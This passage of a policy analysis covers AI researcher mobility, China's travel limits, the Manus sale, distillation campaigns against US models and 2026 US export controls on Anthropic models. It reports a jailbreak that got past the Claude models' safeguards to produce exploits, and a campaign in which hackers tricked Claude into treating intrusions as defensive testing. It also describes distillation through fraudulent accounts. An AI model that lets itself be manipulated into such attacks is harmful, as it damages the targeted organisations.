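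The figures matter for policy because tighter checks on researchers who leave American laboratories would not affect the 145 authors who never had a foreign affiliation.

### Beijing's travel limits

China's government worries about people moving in the other direction. In May 2026 Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing was requiring AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, under rules like those for nuclear scientists. China had long imposed such limits on executives of state companies and on researchers in sensitive fields, but rarely on employees of private companies.

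The State Council, China's cabinet, then broadened the legal basis for restricting travel with new rules on leaving and entering the country, which were published in July and took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials impose exit bans on citizens who have broken rules on technology exports and may endanger China's "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn their scope only from actual cases.

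Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted person's family has to comply. A travelling executive whose family stays at home has a strong reason to come back.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but some of the people who built the models need approval to travel abroad, even on holiday. Chinese officials seem to believe that these people know something the weights don't contain. The officials may be as concerned about unreleased models and future plans as about skill, and they may also fear defections for political reasons. Even so, the policy is consistent with people still holding a great deal of research ability. The American government has acted more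 on the models themselves, and its export rules have kept some foreign staff from using certain models.

Travel limits can drive away the people they are meant to keep. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Those who leave at 25, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict, may never come back. Chinese companies also have to keep their best people from leaving for domestic rivals. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options, and a Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist.

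### The sale of Manus

Beijing has also intervened to stop a whole team from changing owners. In March 2025, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as browsing the web and writing reports. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

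Chinese authorities began an investigation almost immediately. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law. In the spring of 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut Manus off from its operations and data by mid-June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It also said it would delete the data some users had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), the company attributes the step to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world".

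Beijing still had power over the company after its move to Singapore, but its order could reverse only part of what had happened. Even if Meta returned the shares and closed off the data, its engineers would keep whatever they had learned from Manus's staff during several months under the same owner. Butterfly Effect's value also lay in its agent software and the people who built it, so the case is weak evidence of how China would treat the sale of a company with valuable secret weights.

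According to InternetUA's summary, the sale made Chinese officials more worried about losing technology and staff. This worry probably helps explain why the travel limits spread during the year.

### Three explanations for high pay

Companies might pay researchers so much because skilled people make powerful models more productive, because recruits bring rivals' secrets, or because each company expects automation soon and wants to benefit first.

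On the first explanation, a researcher's value grows with the employer's computing budget. Suppose a company spends *C* dollars a year on compute, and a recruit's work lets it get the same results with a fraction *s* less. The hire pays for itself if

s × C > yearly pay

With a budget of $20 billion, a recruit who costs $75 million a year needs to save only 0.375% of the budget to cover that cost. Better models could make such recruits even more valuable, because each person who chooses what to work on would then direct more labour. AI 2027 similarly forecast that a company whose models write all its code would still lose half its research speed without its human researchers.

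The second explanation can also account for the same pay. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a company four months behind its rival could cut its compute needs by about 29% by learning all the rival's methods. On a $20 billion budget, that would save $5.9 billion. A recruit who brought 5% of that saving would nearly cover Meta's top four-year package in a single year. Meta's hiring of people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models fits this explanation, although they were also among the best available.

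The third has some support from researchers, some of whom told Axios that they see the time in which their expertise earns a premium running short, because AI systems will eventually do more of the work. That explains why they would want to move now and take cash, but not why companies agree to pay. A company that expected to replace its researchers in two years would lose money on a four-year pay promise, unless the recruit helped it automate the work before its rivals did. Weng's new job suggests that some companies think this way.

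Other motives complicate all three. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Others wanted more computing power, a say in what their employer builds or a particular technical approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits were coming for the money, according to an anonymous source in Axios.

Since each explanation can justify the same offer, the size of the offers can't separate them. The pattern of pay could.

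| What to measure | People complement models | Companies buy secrets | Last rush before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the largest offers | People with the best record, wherever they worked | People who have just left a leading project | People who can build automated researchers |
| Offers after a year away from the frontier | Fall a little | Fall sharply | Fall a little |
| Pay as models do more research | Rises, at least for those who direct the work | Follows the size of rivals' leads | Rises, then collapses |

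The public cases are mixed. OpenAI can't have rehired Weng to learn its own secrets, and Jumper made his name predicting the shapes of proteins rather than training chatbots, so both moves look more like payment for judgment. Wei and Chung could have brought either secrets or judgment. None of the companies publishes individual pay, and a few famous moves are a poor sample.

To test whether companies are buying secrets, one could match records of offers with each person's last project and the date they left it. One could also check whether a company's models improved soon after it hired a group of researchers, in the specific area where they had worked. The third explanation can't be tested until models choose most of the experiments. If pay keeps rising then, people were complements to the models, and if it collapses, the researchers who took cash in 2025 were right about the market.

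## Late 2024 to autumn 2026: Copying models through their outputs

Theft of model weights is harder to spot than a hire. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. Most accusations in the past two years concern distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

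### What thieves have taken

Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides a laboratory's secrets into finished models, algorithms, training data and hardware. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, named a theft in every category except finished models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. The files Linwei Ding took from Google covered hardware. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

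Four terabytes is about the size of a leading model's weights. Hackers evidently can move that much data out of a company in this industry, though Mercor presumably watched its network less closely than a laboratory watches its weights. The OpenAI breach became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024, so a theft of weights in 2026 could easily still be secret.

### How one model learns from another

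Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues introduced the best-known form of distillation in 2015, for models that recognised images and speech. Such a model gives each possible label a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T, called the temperature, controls how evenly the formula spreads the probabilities. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 10 for dog, 7 for wolf and 0 for car. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and almost zero. At T = 4 they are 64%, 30% and 5%. A student trained to match the second set learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf and not much like a car, which it would not learn from the label "dog" alone.

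Customers of a closed language model usually see only text, so a rival can't copy its full probabilities. Instead, the rival sends the model many prompts and trains on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also often distil commercial models for research without objection.

The student is a separate model with its own architecture and weights, and its developer still has to pay for pre-training, chips and engineers. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a company speed up or skip some stages of development, but not steal a whole model.

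### Why recorded reasoning is worth more than answers

The final answer to a hard problem contains very little information about how to solve it. A student model that sees only the answer must find the steps by trial and error. If a problem takes ten steps and the student gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, gives the student all ten steps to train on.

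In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training one of Alibaba's open-weight models, which had 32 billion weights. It trained one version by reinforcement learning, so the model had to learn good reasoning by trial and error, and another on full solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. On a set of American mathematics contest problems, the first version scored 47% and the second about 73%. A longer run of reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, but it would also have cost more.

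This kind of copying may require few examples. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another of Alibaba's models on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model, and it matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview on contest mathematics. Alibaba's model had already learned most of the mathematics, and the examples mainly trained it to work through a problem at length.

This is why laboratories often hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such an explanation may not match how the model reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

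A rival can also have the teacher grade answers against a set of criteria, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle become better than its teacher on some tasks.

Training on another model's replies works less well for tasks outside the area those replies cover. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged the models about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests found little or no progress on tasks the replies had hardly covered. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They had at most 13 billion weights and saw no long reasoning traces, so today's distillers probably get more from each reply.

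### Anthropic's disclosure

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1%. Most of the prompts were meant to elicit coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning by AI agents. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

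Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

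Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It also competes with the three companies and used the disclosure to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But the details are specific enough for the companies to contradict, and two of Anthropic's American rivals reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare reported that Google had described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

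If each reply averaged 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges produced 16 billion tokens, or about 12 billion words. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading system. They would also equal only about 0.6% of a pre-training text of two trillion words. Distilled replies therefore can't replace much of pre-training, but they matter in post-training, where developers use far less data and good examples are expensive to make.

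### The September advisory

The American government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that foreign campaigns let companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

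On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI went much further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies say it copied |
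|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Software engineering and mathematics, for the Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| Alibaba | No figure | Software engineering, customer service and image creation, for the Qwen models |
| StepFun | No figure | Coding and agent skills, for Step 4 |
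| Z.AI | No figure | Reasoning |

The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and said the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

### What outsiders can check

The advisory has more detail than any earlier government statement, but most of it is assertion. The agencies name the models each company copied without publishing account records, sample prompts or a token count for most of the companies. The advisory also repeats some industry reports, including the one about MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so it is only partly independent of them. The agencies may have intelligence they can't release.

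Some entries are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which could explain some of the entries but not the stated dates. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, whose weights are public. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, but they suggest someone assembled the lists carelessly.

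The claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence, because a few thousand traces could improve a model more than billions of tokens. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test, and they have no reason to publish the results.

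The statement about the Chinese government is also an inference. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. Chinese officials could have known about the practice without ordering it, and they could have learned of it from Anthropic's announcement.

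The agencies are right that $5.6 million was not the full cost of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covers only the final training run, which it priced at $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours of chip time. But paying for distilled data would hardly change the total, since a billion tokens at $15 per million cost $15,000. The figure leaves out the research behind the teacher models and DeepSeek's own earlier experiments.

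### The recommended defences

The agencies asked American companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the replies to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. An altered reply might contain less reasoning or reach the right answer by a different route. The company would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew could look for another way to access the model.

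Secretly altering replies could hurt many legitimate customers. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, and a detector caught 95% of distillers but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to legitimate customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. A company could avoid most of this harm by acting only when many accounts behave alike, but it would then miss small campaigns. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes to the replies they get, but a company would first have to recognise which accounts belong to these researchers and evaluators.

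Sharing information also faces a practical obstacle, because the agencies did not specify who would run the exchange or what legal protection competing companies would have. Toner favours sharing threat intelligence because it also helps against other kinds of misuse, and warns that a narrow focus on distillation could distract from hackers and insiders.

### Breach of contract or theft

Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry said the allegations had no legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li,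 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

China's Ministry of Commerce had already replied to a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. According to the Georgetown centre's introduction to the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but the second does not support the first. An American company that distils its own model, or another's with permission, is also different from a competitor that opens accounts under false names.

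DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge. During peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, the company told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Developers who train on the web can therefore distil a rival's model to some extent without meaning to.

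Sources disagree on whether deliberate distillation is theft. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) called it theft of trade secrets, while the agencies themselves described it as a violation of terms of use. Toner called it a breach of contract, because the companies had agreed not to train competing models on the replies. Fudan University published a commentary arguing that Washington was stretching its older complaint about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation.

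Under American trade secret law, liability depends partly on whether someone acquired a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. Buying a product and studying how it behaves is reverse engineering. Distillation through an honest account looks much like that, while using fraudulent accounts looks more like misrepresentation. The developer would still have to show that the distiller obtained a secret, which is difficult when any customer could have bought the same answer. Its case would be stronger for reasoning that it hides from customers. Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data by distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets improperly.

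Copyright gives the developers less help, since American law doesn't protect text that has no human author. Distillation differs greatly in practice from a case such as Ding's, in which prosecutors could show that he copied particular confidential files, because a distiller copies replies that the developer's own system sent to it.

### How much distillation explains

No independent researcher has published a convincing figure for the share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation. According to Just Security, the gain from any campaign was hard to measure from outside. Toner told the senators that distillation clearly helped, but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly. She thought several other factors were at least as important, and warned against assuming that China's progress depends on theft.

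Distillation also limits how closely a follower can keep up. A company can't copy a model's replies before it can use the model, so it lags by at least

time before the teacher's release + time to collect replies + time to train and launch the student

If an American laboratory uses a model internally for two months, and a rival then needs one month to collect its replies and another to train and launch, the rival is four months behind. That is close to recent estimates of the Chinese lag, but a company that copied nothing could be just as far behind, as DeepSeek may have been when it followed OpenAI's o1 with R1. The lag would be better evidence of copying if Chinese models were consistently closer to the frontier in the skills they had allegedly copied than in other skills.

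### Narrow skills or research ability

The campaigns mostly sought skills useful in AI research, such as writing code, running software tools and working through technical problems. A company that improves its model's coding can give its researchers better assistants, so distillation does transfer some research ability. It is much less clear that it transfers the ability to choose good experiments. That judgment depends on a laboratory's unpublished results, and checking a choice can take weeks of computing. A rival could ask a public model to choose between thousands of pairs of experiments and train on its answers, but it would copy the model's bad choices along with its good ones and have no easy way to tell them apart.

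According to the agencies, as well as copying Claude, MiniMax used it directly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine its own software. Using a public model this way gives a company the model's full ability at once, but only until the developer closes the account, whereas a distilled copy is weaker but permanent.

So far, distilled models have probably learned mainly narrower skills. Researchers could test this by giving a suspected student and its teacher the same long research projects and short coding problems. If the student nearly matched the teacher on the coding problems but fell far behind on the projects, it would have learned the component skills without the ability to combine them. Neither distillation nor renting gives a rival access to a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The rival would need the weights, or an insider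 who could use the model on its behalf.

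## January 2025 to 2026: Export controls reach weights and model access

A foreign rival can gain access to a closed model by taking its weights or by using it through an account. Since January 2025 the United States has applied export law first to the transfer of weights and then, for 18 days in June 2026, to any use of two Anthropic models by foreigners. Officials developed that law for machine tools, chemicals and blueprints, and it fits AI models awkwardly.

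### How licensing works

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The bureau keeps a numbered list of controlled items. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. The bureau can also require a licence for an unlisted item, for instance when it might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

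The bureau announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. It normally grants them under a presumption of approval and refuses them under a presumption of denial, unless the applicant shows why its case is different. A licence exception lets a company skip the application if it meets certain conditions.

People can also carry technical information abroad in their memory, which is why the deemed export rule exists. Under the rule, showing controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California counts as an export to India. Lawyers call this disclosure a "release". American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country the export is counted as going to.

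The rule assumes that people keep what they have seen. That is true of a training technique, and of a weight file if the engineer can copy it. It is much less true of a model that someone can only query, because the user keeps the answers but loses access to the model when the account closes.

### Category 4E091

In its last week in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about 100 days to do that many.

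The bureau used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so a company would know early whether its model would need a licence. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and sorting the data. The bureau left smaller models unrestricted because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

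Open-weight models were exempt at any size. The bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting anyone download them outweighed the risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Users could also train an open model further without a licence, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the best open model's training compute, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt too, since nobody would have a reason to smuggle them. A strong open release from a Chinese company could therefore have freed weaker American closed models from licensing.

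For weights that remained controlled, the rule's treatment depended on who would hold them and where. It favoured 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

| What a company does | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Publishes its weights for anyone to download | No licence |
| Keeps closed frontier weights in its own data centre in Germany or Brazil, if its headquarters are in the United States or a favoured country | No licence, provided the site meets security conditions |
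| Sells closed frontier weights to a company in Brazil or China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Lets a customer in Brazil use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Lets a Brazilian employee of an American laboratory work with the weights | No deemed export licence |

The bureau gave two reasons for the presumption of denial. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and nobody could do much to stop further copying after a single leak. Laboratories could still sell access to their models almost anywhere, because the bureau was regulating where the weights were stored, not who used the model.

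The bureau also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad if they were above the threshold and had been trained on chips subject to American export controls. A laboratory in the United Arab Emirates that used Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send its weights to Egypt. It could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights, even though the rule was meant to stop weights from spreading. The bureau also warned American cloud companies about training such models for the American subsidiaries of firms based outside the favoured countries, because the subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent.

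The threshold would have become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching the smallest model the rule covered in January 2025 would have taken only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by November 2026. A small model trained specifically for AI research could also have stayed outside the category. The bureau admitted that better measures of ability might appear and said it would consider them.

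### What a licence does about theft

Export licensing binds the companies that hold model weights lawfully, and it can stop them from selling them to a buyer who might pass them on. It affects theft only indirectly, by influencing where lawful copies are kept and how well their holders guard them.

This was the purpose of the security conditions. To use the exception for weights abroad, a company had to make sure the recipient had put specific protections in place. The conditions didn't apply to data centres in the United States, where American laboratories train many of their models and a spy service might look first.

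Suppose a laboratory keeps copies of the weights in ten data centres, six at home and four abroad, each with an independent 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 40%. If the conditions halved the risk at the four foreign sites, the total would fall to 34%. The benefit would be much larger if the foreign sites were the weak ones, and the bureau thought the risk of diversion was higher in some countries.

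Companies never had to comply with these conditions. Most of the rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but the date for the weight-storage conditions was 15 January 2026.

### Eighteen months on paper

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* quotes the announcement as saying that a replacement would follow "in the future". The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

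Much of the opposition to the rule concerned its other half, which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. The weights category was abandoned along with the caps. The text formally stayed in the regulations, though, and the law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors to determine whether the announcement legally counted as a rule.

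The bureau sent a final replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). When a dispute over a particular model arose that June, the United States had a category for weights but did not enforce it, and it had no published rule on foreigners' use of models.

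### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing mandatory controls on two of its models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States.

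Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that it needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

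Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because an American in Toronto was allowed to use the models and a Canadian in Ohio was not. The company would have had to check every user's nationality or residency status.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They expect governments to treat this as a security problem, since frontier models are becoming useful for defending networks. Few could build their own, because the cost of a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models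 in reserve. Since Chinese companies now lead in open models, a control on American models may send some allied customers to Chinese developers.

### The stated reason

The letter was about hacking. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let a user have the models find zero-days and write working code to exploit them. The letter cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

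Neither ground concerned AI research. Nothing in the public record suggests that Lutnick acted because a foreign laboratory might use Mythos 5 to build its next model, so the case is poor evidence that the government regards models as copyable researchers. The case is still relevant because a ban on foreign access works the same way whatever the motive.

The worry about hacking had a precedent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations and got into a few. The hackers used Claude as a service, so they didn't need to steal its weights.

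It is more doubtful that the letter was a good response. Anthropic said the reported weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If that was right, an attacker could have switched to another American model. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

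Open models would have been a weaker substitute. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which put them in roughly the position of an attacker who has found a way around those safeguards. A ban covering all the leading American models would thus have denied foreign hackers much more that summer than a ban covering one company's models did.

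### Exemptions and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

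Commerce ended the directive altogether on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The government also used informal pressure. On the day of the second letter, another American developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for future releases. Such a request requires no licence or legal theory, and a company that has just seen a competitor's products become unavailable has good reason to agree.

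### A laboratory that can't share its model with its staff

AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals. Under the January 2025 rule, an American laboratory could have let them work with the weights without a deemed export licence. Under the June 2026 letter, by contrast, a foreign employee at Anthropic could not lawfully use Fable 5 to design an experiment, even in the same office as American colleagues who could.

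The cost depends on how much the model contributes to research. Let *f* be the share of researchers who are foreign nationals, and let *m* be how many times more a researcher gets done with the restricted model than with the best unrestricted one. If only the foreign staff lose the model, the laboratory keeps this fraction of its research output:

((1 − f) × m + f) ÷ m

If everybody loses it, the laboratory keeps 1 ÷ m. The table assumes that 40% of the researchers are foreign nationals.

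| Gain from the restricted model (*m*) | Output if foreign staff lose it | Output if everybody loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 93% | 83% |
| 1.5 times | 87% | 67% |
| 3 times | 73% | 33% |
| 10 times | 64% | 10% |

The letter would have been a nuisance if the model were only slightly better than the one before it. If the model were a good automated researcher, losing access to it would have harmed the laboratory about as much as dismissing the researchers who could no longer use it. The letter might also have completely stopped the work of a team led by a foreign national while leaving an all-American team unaffected.

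The laboratory could soften the effect by reassigning people. Foreign staff could propose experiments while American colleagues ran the model, though a colleague who passed on the model's technical answers might be making a deemed export. Staff could also go back to older models, which the letter didn't cover. These arrangements might be enough for 18 days, but over two years the foreign researchers would probably leave, and a laboratory in London or Paris could hire them by offering a model they were allowed to use.

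A rule of this kind reduces the number of people who can misuse or leak a model, but it excludes them by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will take a bribe. It also restricts access to models, whereas China's travel limits keep researchers in the country and let them use whatever their employers have built. If American laboratories depend on foreign talent more than Chinese ones do, the American approach hurts its own side more.

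### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter rested on a claim that no earlier American export rule had made, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described as expanding the law to the mere use of a model. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count as a release of technology. The dispute is over whether letting someone send a prompt and get a reply also counts.

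The bureau's past advice supports the critics. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule the bureau added that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, so potential access is not enough. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code.

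Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, then the answers do reveal something about the technology. The essay's counterargument is a close parallel with object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code.

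The distillation argument also falls short of what Commerce needs. It might justify limiting bulk access or access by competing developers, but not cutting off a Canadian who asks a model to check a contract. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of conducting millions of exchanges through thousands of false accounts, and even those probably transferred narrow skills more than research ability.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which each answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An answer does reach the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that they would help to make. Anthropic might also have argued that the rules exempt software already in wide public use, although selling accounts under conditions is not the same as publishing the software.

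The government has other powers, but none fits well. Treasury sanctions already limit some cloud services to Russia, but the same statute bars officials from restricting "informational materials", and a court might well decide that a chatbot's answers count as such.

### The lawsuit and the bill

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress had given it.

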